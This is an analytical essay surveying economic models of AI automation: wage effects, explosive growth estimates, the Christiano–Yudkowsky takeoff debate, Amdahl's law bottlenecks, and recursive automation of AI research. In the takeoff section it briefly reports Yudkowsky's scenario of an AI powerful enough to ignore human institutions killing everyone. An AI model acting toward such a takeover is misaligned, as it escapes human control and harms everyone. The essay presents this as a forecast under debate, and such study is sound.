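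The factor of three affects the result more than the assumption of 22 per cent growth does, although that assumption seems circular, since the model is supposed to explain fast growth. With ordinary growth of 2.8 per cent per head, the same change would take about six years. If the human advantage were also a hundred times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, rather than three times, the change would take about fifteen years. Today's gap between AI's skill at writing and its skill at housework suggests that the range across the whole economy is much wider than a factor of three.

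### Do the human tasks run out?

Wages in the continuum model depend on the jobs where people have the greatest advantage over machines. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it rises steeply enough without limit, wages can keep growing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model around this distinction. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, ideally by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks low and walking over rough ground ranks high. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those below a moving line.

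The human brain can do only a finite amount of computing, which suggests that the complexity of tasks has a maximum. If so, machines would be able to do every task after a finite time. If complexity has no maximum, there would always be some harder tasks that machines can't yet do. Law and custom could also reserve some work for people, such as that of judges and priests.

Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each automatable task than labour for each human-only task. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, this holds until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people must do tasks that machines also do, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. Wages start to fall before labour stops being scarce. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations,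 with tasks that are strong complements, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent.

That illustration holds the amount of capital fixed. But automation makes investment more profitable, and new capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster. Suppose there are always some tasks that only humans can do, and machines become able to do a constant percentage of them each year. With the parameter values from Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formulas give the following long-run wage growth.

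| Remaining human-only tasks automated each year | 1% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage growth per year | 2% | 10% | 18% | 12% | 2% | 0% |

Faster automation benefits workers up to a rate of 9 per cent, because it lets plentiful capital do more while people concentrate on the work that still requires them. Above 9 per cent, investment can't keep up, and above 18 per cent, labour is no longer scarce. Technology with the same final capabilities can therefore make wages boom or collapse, depending on how fast automation happens.

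Korinek and Suh also simulated two scenarios in which automation becomes complete, one after 20 years and the other after 5. Wages collapse in both, after only about three years in the faster one, and growth settles at 18 per cent a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages also collapse, but they start rising again around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough capital.

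The figures of 20 and 5 years are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton guessed in 2023. The 18 per cent growth rate comes almost directly from the assumption that a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for impatience, then dividing by 2 for people's reluctance to postpone consumption, gives 0.18. If capital produced 0.3 units, growth would be 8 per cent. The simulations are good for comparing scenarios but much less reliable as estimates of how fast an automated economy would grow.

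Physical work is an obvious candidate for the tasks that remain, because many physical skills that are easy for people are hard for machines (Moravec's paradox). *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out when such tasks would keep people employed. If computing power levels off, they can do so if automating them would take a large enough amount of it, even a finite one. If computing power grows without limit, human work is sure to persist when at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

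### Automating production alone

Growth accelerated in Hanson's model because computer prices fell, but in other models it can accelerate without falling prices. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed what happens if AI automates production while research goes on as before. In their simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes and output is Y = AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labor, and A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, machines build more machines, and output grows exponentially without any new technology. If A rises, growth speeds up, so the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

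Hanson's model had diminishing returns, so accumulating capital couldn't sustain growth. Here, doubling the number of machines doubles output. Trammell and Korinek conclude that, under almost any standard assumptions, automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically and drive labour's share of income towards zero. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so, which a later section covers.

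Wages don't have to fall when workers' share of income vanishes, because total income is growing rapidly. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the natives, wages return to their old level once investment has caught up. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain, although those who do the same work as the newcomers may lose. But better robots can draw investment away from the tools that people work with. In one of their examples, where tools account for a third of output in the human sector, wages rise only if that sector's technology improves at least half as fast as the robots do.

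The survey also notes, following Hanson, that machines can become competitive without getting cheaper, because ordinary growth raises the wages of the workers they would replace. Suppose a robot that can do any job always costs $500,000 a year to own and run. If wages start at $50,000 and grow by 2 per cent a year, the robot becomes worth buying after about 116 years. So if machines that can do all human work are possible at any fixed price, continued growth will eventually make them profitable.

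Firms also have to pay for these machines, and some of the money comes from workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that rapid automation could cut wages, and with them the savings that finance more automation. If continued automation needs $100 billion of investment a year and the owners of machines and AI save only $70 billion, workers' savings must supply the other $30 billion. "Automation breakaway" happens when the owners' savings are enough to finance all the investment. Edhan and Hellman stress that this threshold is financial and doesn't correspond to any particular level of technology. Accumulating more AI always moves the economy towards it. Labour income falls on the way if AI is a close enough substitute for human work, and rises if it isn't.

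### Could growth reach 30 per cent a year?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. They estimate that this is about as likely as not to happen this century if AI can do nearly all human work. They consider nine objections and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. The odds are still only about even because several objections together are more likely to prevent it than any one alone, and because the estimate relies on applying the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

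One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth assumes no new technology, only a rapidly growing stock of digital workers. Its weakness is that it depends on the price of a digital worker. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they use, matching this costs about $15,000 per worker, excluding any robot body, and growth passes 30 per cent if the economy saves a fifth of its output, which is an ordinary rate. But the same source's high estimate for the brain is ten times greater. At $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to save all its output to reach 30 per cent growth. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

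Growth could stall because the supply of land and sunlight is fixed, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that these limits are far away. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and towns and cities cover only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If these figures allow output to grow about a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would reach the limit in less than 18 years. The argument therefore supports a short burst of explosive growth, but a longer period would need large gains in efficiency.

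In Trammell and Korinek's model, land limits growth from the start. Growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to reproducible capital. That share is about two-thirds today, because it includes wages. If machines replaced labour and only land's 5 per cent remained, growth would be about 13 times as fast for the same rate of progress. If scarcity pushed land's share up to 20 per cent, growth would be a little over three times as fast. Scarce land is also bad for workers. Korinek and Suh found that with a fixed resource earning 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation goes no faster than usual.

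**Regulation.** Governments could restrict the training of large models, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, given the wealth and military power at stake. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the policy, and Parliament had repealed it by the 1840s. However, England was trying to stop other countries from copying its machines. It is much easier for a government to require human judges in its own courts, and similar rules in enough sectors could leave human bottlenecks throughout the economy.

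If automation is slow enough, it could increase output enormously without causing explosive growth. Growing ten-thousandfold over 80 years requires only about 12 per cent a year. At a steady 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, the same increase takes 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think that the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation is 30 to 40 years, which is close to that threshold. They add that growth wouldn't be steady. When tasks are complements, automating the last few raises output the most, so growth would be slow at first and very fast near the end.

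The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes the equations in these growth models. When capital alone drives growth, the outcome is very sensitive to whether capital's exponent is exactly one. If it is slightly lower, growth from accumulation eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates towards infinity. On this view, Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth more or less by assuming it.

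The criticism is correct that growth cannot become infinite, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that growth could be ten times faster for some decades. In Trammell and Korinek's version with land, the exponent is below one, which prevents growth from accelerating without limit. But an exponent of 0.95 still multiplies technological progress by 20, compared with 10 for an exponent of 0.9 and 5 for 0.8. The size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has been able to measure in an automated economy.

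The Foundation for American Innovation notes that US productivity seems to have grown by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, with one change of pace in 130 years, around 1930. It expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, perhaps dramatically, but finds sustained growth of 30 per cent hard to imagine. This record is useful evidence about new technologies in general, but weaker evidence about AI that can replace workers, because nobody could manufacture labour, the economy's most important input, during those 130 years.

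The critique's final objection is that there may not be enough demand for all this output, since even a very rich person has only 24 hours a day in which to enjoy things. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that raising each person's consumption may be harder than feeding a larger population, but they reply that just giving everyone the standard of living of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over. That seems enough to sustain a long boom, though not an endless one.

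Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector that complement each other. Better teaching materials, for example, help a school only so much if it lacks teachers and classrooms. If the physical sector doesn't grow, the gains from better AI level off, however fast AI improves. In their baseline simulation, wages rise as machines take over intelligence tasks and then fall as workers crowd into physical ones. If the two sectors were good substitutes, AI could go on raising output much further. Kording and Marinescu suggest that economists and AI experts disagree largely about how easily one sector can replace the other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. The baseline value for this elasticity comes from a study of capital and labour in manufacturing, so it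 is little more than a placeholder. The physical sector could also grow, since AI could help to design and build robots.

Trammell and Korinek found no sign of a new regime in the data up to 2025. Growth wasn't rising, and capital and labour were still complements. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030 without assigning probabilities to its scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI makes output 1.6 per cent higher by 2030. In the extreme scenario, output is 32 per cent higher and growing by 15 per cent a year, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages are 34 per cent higher. AI does less than half of today's cognitive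 work in that scenario and there are no advances in robotics, so growth takes off well before machines can replace workers in general. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the statistics for 2026 would look much the same in either case, and the lack of change up to 2025 may not settle much.

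## How much changes before AI can do everything?

Gradualists expect growth to take off before machines can replace workers in general, much as in that extreme scenario. They argue that systems slightly below human level will come first and that people will use them, so the world will have changed enormously by the time AI can do everything. Crossing human level would then make little difference by itself.

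### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's answers

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the most powerful AI will appear in a world already in upheaval. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he claims, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that brings almost the same growth rate and military power. He also argues that if a certain budget could buy an AI able to take over the world, then spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that could only transform the world would almost certainly have been worthwhile. Christiano expects investors to foresee this, so he concludes that someone will build the weaker system first and profit from it.

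Christiano turned this into a test by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. The test is easier to pass than it sounds. If growth starts at 3 per cent and triples every year, to 9, 27, 81 and then 243 per cent, output more than doubles over the four years before the last one, so the prediction holds. If growth quadruples every year instead, to 12, 48 and 192 per cent, the prediction fails. Christiano called the passing case a slow takeoff, but AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for transitions that take decades or centuries, and "moderate" for those that take months or years.

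The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) starts with Yudkowsky's answers to the essay. He accepts the first premise but thinks it doesn't matter. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, physicists had one that was almost critical, and it produced hardly any power. He also says that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80 per cent slower than the Flyer.

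Yudkowsky thought the second premise doesn't follow from the first. A system can share 95 per cent of its successor's technology and have far less than 95 per cent of its effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. A stronger tool may also make little difference if the obstacle lies elsewhere. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps when bureaucracy takes up nearly all the remaining time. For the same reason, Yudkowsky expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore human institutions killed everyone. Christiano's test would then fail even if the technology had been improving smoothly for years.

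Most of Yudkowsky's examples are single products, and whole industries seem to develop more smoothly. He partly concedes this, saying that an industry like AI may well earn money before its final breakthrough, but he doesn't think the money would change the outcome.

Christiano responded that people improve AI at some rate, and AI contributes a little. AI's contribution grows faster than theirs, so at some point it overtakes them. But this should happen when the two contributions are about the same size, and he saw no reason why AI would by then be doubling its impact in seconds rather than in something like a year. Similar arithmetic for a whole economy illustrates such a takeoff. Suppose people produce 100 units of output, growing by 3 per cent a year, and AI produces 1 unit, doubling every year.

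| Year | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of output | 2% | 7% | 22% | 51% | 80% |
| Growth of total output over the year | 4% | 7% | 15% | 37% | 68% |

AI's output grows at a constant rate, yet total growth rises from 4 to 68 per cent in eight years. This economy passes Christiano's test, because total output more than doubles between years 3 and 7 and never doubles within one year. If AI's output doubled every three months instead, total growth would go from 4 per cent to 18 per cent to more than 200 per cent in successive years, and the economy would fail the test. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* also argues that AI can develop gradually and still have no major effect on output until it is about to transform the economy.

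Some recent figures look more like the second case. The newsletter Import AI describes a paper in which economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada find that the US AI economy is growing by 2,000 per cent a year, though this growth barely shows up in GDP statistics. At that rate it doubles in less than three months. But a service whose quantity grows so fast probably also gets much cheaper, so its value may be growing far more slowly.

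Both men can point to developments since 2021. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve in small steps and make programming much faster, though in 2021 he thought the newest one, Codex, was still not useful. In early 2026 Jones noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Yudkowsky can point to output, which has stayed on trend, but this isn't strong evidence for his view because Christiano also expects little change in output while AI's share of it is small.

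Christiano did name a case in which he would expect a sudden takeoff. People might refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or be unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The abrupt change would then come from a decision about how to use AI.

### The same formula, two predictions

Ngo gave a more general reason to expect few thresholds when he argued, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, that humans will always fill in for whatever AI can't yet do. Of a hundred tasks that science or industry requires, AI might do five at first and fifteen a bit later, while people do the rest. The process speeds up as AI takes on more tasks, but AI doesn't take over from people on any single day.

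This seems right about the handover, but the speed-up can still be very uneven, because the people who fill the gaps work at human speed. Say that a project takes one year, and that machines take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast. The human part still takes 1 − p years and the machine part now takes p/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors.

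| Share of the work automated | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up if machines are 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Speed-up if machines are 1,000 times as fast | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| Speed-up if machines take no time at all | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

The researcher Carl Shulman used the bottom row as an analogy for AI. If people automate AI development step by step, the work still done by humans limits overall progress until near the end, and then progress could speed up sharply. The top row shows that this depends on how fast the machines are. If they are only 10 times as fast as people, automating the last 1 per cent of the work makes the whole process just 9 per cent faster. If they are 1,000 times as fast, it makes the process 11 times as fast as before.

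Christiano disputes that people would be a bottleneck of this kind. He expects that people will be improving a process's output only modestly by the time they leave it completely. A company that could run its research 1,000 times as fast by skipping human review would presumably accept much worse reviews, and so would drop human reviewers well before AI was as good as they were. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how Go programs replaced human players. Christiano's point seems sound for steps that a company is free to skip, but it doesn't apply to steps that the law requires or that the result depends on, such as a clinical trial.

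In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman argues that superintelligence will take longer to arrive than in *AI 2027*, a forecast of how it could happen within a few years. Newman adds up the forecast's median estimates and finds that people would need well over a century to get there without AI's help or more computing power. The forecast shortens this to a few years by assuming that AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 once it surpasses the best programmers, by 25 once it surpasses the best AI researchers, and eventually by 2,000. Under Amdahl's law, a factor of 25 is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up is less than 4 per cent of the total. For a factor of 2,000, it must be less than 0.05 per cent, or about one hour in a working year.

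Newman doubted that the exceptions would be so small. AI research also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. *AI 2027* had argued that AI could make up for a slow step by doing another step better. If AI chose much better experiments, for instance, research could go more than twice as fast even if running them took as long as before. Newman answered that research has many parts and that good choices can't make up for a delay in every one of them.

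In the comments, one of the forecasters said that their estimates already took bottlenecks into account. Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" can by definition do the researcher's whole job, so it never has to wait for a human to do part of it. Much of his argument still holds, however, because activities that are hard for AI to master can delay the arrival of such a system, even if they don't slow it down afterward.

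Shulman and Newman describe different ends of the same curve. Speed stays fairly low until machines do almost all the work, and then it rises sharply. But the formula doesn't include how quickly machines take over the work, and the speed-up over time depends on that. If they take over ten percentage points of the original work every year and do it instantly, the speed-up is 2 after five years and 10 after nine, and it grows without limit during the tenth. If they instead take over half of the remaining work every year, the speed-up is 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years. It keeps doubling every year without a final surge, because some work always remains.

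A surge near full automation therefore requires the last tasks to be automated about as quickly as the earlier ones. One commenter on Newman's post expected roughly that, with full automation arriving at about the same time everywhere except in vision and physical work. Newman expected a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, and most economists who have modelled the question agree with him.

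### Weak links and cost disease

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) presents a growth model that combines weak links, the scarce tasks that limit total output, with cost disease. Cost disease, which the economist William Baumol observed in 1967, is the tendency of sectors where productivity rises fast, such as farming, to shrink as a share of the economy while sectors where it rises slowly grow.

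For example, take a service that requires $50 of computing and $50 of a person's time. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the service costs $50.50, and computing falls from half of the bill to 1 per cent. Another hundredfold improvement would save less than 50 cents. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and his co-authors put it. Jones points out that this has already happened to computers, which are everywhere but account for a smaller share of US income because their prices dropped so fast.

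Automation works against cost disease because machines keep taking over new tasks. In the model, the two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, as in the halving example, output can grow at a steady exponential rate. In the case Aghion and colleagues simulate, capital's share of income rises to about a third and stays there, so workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero.

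Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5 the exponent is one, and this is the bottom row of Amdahl's law again. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would make the economy about 2 per cent bigger. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of it would add 50 per cent to output if σ is 0.5, and just under a fifth at their preferred value of 0.3.

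These gains are so small partly because the formula doesn't account for workers changing jobs. If all the displaced cognitive workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 per cent with σ at 0.3, even without new capital. Moving and retraining take years, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to the first few years than to the long run.

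Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, using a model where automation helps produce ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. They run this simulation with three endings, and the growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, people always have to do a few per cent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

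So decades of smooth growth would be poor evidence against a late surge. The date of the surge is much less certain. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. That version starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the present economy. The historical figures behind both versions are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over each year, which they call a heroic measurement. They estimate that machines across private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this drops to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate.

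In his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones concludes that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the practical conclusion in its title. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises the simulations and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows for. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks, and past automation is little help in predicting that if AI is unlike earlier machines.

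Weak links also help explain why workers can do well when AI takes over most of their job. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their job, and that automating even 75 per cent of a job's tasks can raise its pay. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could take over their whole job. In an occupation like that, the final step to full automation matters much more than the earlier ones.

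However, explosive growth might not require automating the whole economy. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky admits that automating 99 per cent of what science and technology require could have far less effect than automating all of it. But he thinks it might be enough to fully automate a small set of activities, such as designing and making computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. These could produce more of one another even if courts and hospitals weren't automated. AI would still have to automate every step within that set, and Karnofsky says he hasn't shown in detail how it could.

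### Stopping at partial automation

Firms may not want to automate the last part of a task even when they can. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that using AI for the part it does cheaply and paying people to do the rest is often the cheapest choice in the long run, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before.

In a simple example, a firm pays people $100,000 a year to do a task. An AI system that leaves a share e of the work to people costs $1,000/e a year, so halving the leftover work doubles the AI's cost.

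| Share left to people | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the AI | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the people | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $52,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $101,000 |

The firm does best by stopping at 90 per cent automation. Going to 99 per cent would cost more than having no AI at all.

Li and colleagues estimated the cost curve for computer vision by varying the data, training and model size in experiments. They identified 420 visual tasks in the US economy and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy these tasks require. At the level of a single firm, automation is cost-effective for about 11 per cent of employers' labour spending on these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation.

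The share rises sharply when many firms use the same system and split the cost of developing it. If a hundred firms shared the AI in the example, each would pay $10/e and would do best to leave only 1 per cent of the work to people. General-purpose language models are already shared in nearly this way, so the 11 per cent figure is probably too low for them. Cheaper AI has the same effect. In the example, a hundredfold fall in cost cuts the work left to people from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and by Amdahl's law the process could then run up to ten times as fast. Firms could therefore make very large gains as the human part shrank, even if they never automated the whole process.

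### From 20 per cent to 100 per cent

Davidson's 2023 model, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, so the milestones concern work that could be automated, whether or not it has been.

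Davidson's model measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, although he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. Effective compute grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets. If people did all the research, it would grow about threefold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years.

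He then simulates human investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, which lengthens the eight years to twelve. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy shortens the twelve to five. Finally, he runs the simulation many times with different assumptions, including some in which AI research is easier to automate than other work. The median result is about three years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

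The early speed-ups in this account are modest. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson guesses that automating 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 per cent about 1.8 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives at most 1.25 and 1.67, so he assumes slightly weaker bottlenecks than the formula implies. He reaches his three-year estimate without any jump in capability, mostly because effective compute was already growing fast and AI's help compounds as it takes on more of the work.

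It is hard to say whether the three years have begun. By the measure that Korinek and colleagues use, AI's reach in cognitive occupations averages 22 per cent of working time, which is close to Davidson's starting point. But their measure differs from his in important ways, since it records tasks for which people make significant use of Anthropic's Claude and counts use as an assistant at half weight. It can therefore count tasks that AI couldn't take over, and may miss tasks that AI could take over but that hardly anyone uses it for yet. If the three years began in mid-2026, Davidson's median would put the automation of all cognitive tasks within reach by about mid-2029. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is slower, with about 80 per cent of cognitive work within AI's reach by 2030.

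An early start would also be evidence about the model's other assumptions. Davidson's median guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10^36 operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and the model's median date for such AI was 2043. That implies AI would reach 20 per cent around 2040. If it has already reached 20 per cent, it was much easier to develop than he assumed, and in his model easier development also means a shorter transition. With a requirement of 10^31 operations, he would raise the chance of a transition lasting less than a year from about 25 per cent to about 40 per cent.

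AI's uneven skills are evidence that the remaining tasks will take longer to automate. Davidson thinks the gap might be large mainly because AI could automate a fifth of all tasks by using its special strengths, such as memory and speed, and still be far from automating the rest. He notes that machines may already have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything. Kelly and colleagues found that current models have trouble with pictures, which suggests that AI may have reached 20 per cent in the same uneven way. Davidson's model also leaves out training data as an input and the delays in putting a finished system to use.

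Davidson expected those delays to matter. He thought AI deployment would take about ten years to rise from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, provided that people could keep AI under control. The figures for mid-2026 are consistent with a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can do about 14 per cent of all work in the US economy, but that people use it for only about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of the total.

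## When AI can replace AI researchers

An AI company can use its newest system in its own research at once, without waiting years for other firms to adopt it. A machine that does AI research also produces better AI, which can then do that research better. This sets AI research apart from other work, such as reading medical scans, where the diagnoses a machine produces don't make the next machine any better at the job.

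This loop is the basis of Good's 1965 argument that a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think this conclusion is too hasty, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the machines might run short of something that intelligence can't supply, such as computers to test their ideas on.

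Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Such an acceleration could happen without capabilities getting anywhere close to infinite.

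### Full automation of AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines full automation as AI that can do every task in AI research and development, and so could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. This definition is close to the research-automation threshold but leaves out the cost of running the AI.

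What happens next depends heavily on cost. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can run a huge number of copies on the same machines. Forethought put the number at probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 and many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

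But the first system that can do everything may be very expensive to run. Forethought considers one that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, or about as much as the company's existing staff. Forethought expects efficiency improvements to fix this soon afterwards. It estimates that efficiency doubles every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take about five years, though AI's own help would shorten that.

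Forethought uses a toy model to show what could happen once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, because the easy discoveries come first.

| Doubling of efficiency | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
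| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

In both cases, AI does all the research, and research gets harder. In the upper case, it gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress fizzles out. In the lower case, the workforce grows faster, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

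### When acceleration sustains itself

People and AI currently share the work of AI research, and the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive also covers this case. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given quality. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

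Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They may directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the search. With human labour and computing power held fixed, the total effect is

E = s + a × b,

where all the letters stand for elasticities. The direct effect is s. A one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by a per cent, and a one per cent gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by b per cent. Acceleration sustains itself only if E is greater than one.

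To see why the threshold is one, suppose efficiency doubles. If the amount of improvement found each month also doubles, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage. Percentage growth speeds up if the monthly amount more than doubles and slows down if it less than doubles. Economists have found that s alone is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

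As an example with invented numbers, suppose s is 0.6 and a is 1. The total, E, is then 1.2 if b is 0.6 and 0.8 if b is 0.2. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last, which is 0.87 times as long when E is 1.2 and 1.15 times as long when E is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take the following number of months.

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 11th |
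| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total elasticity 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Total elasticity 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 24.0 | 48.0 |

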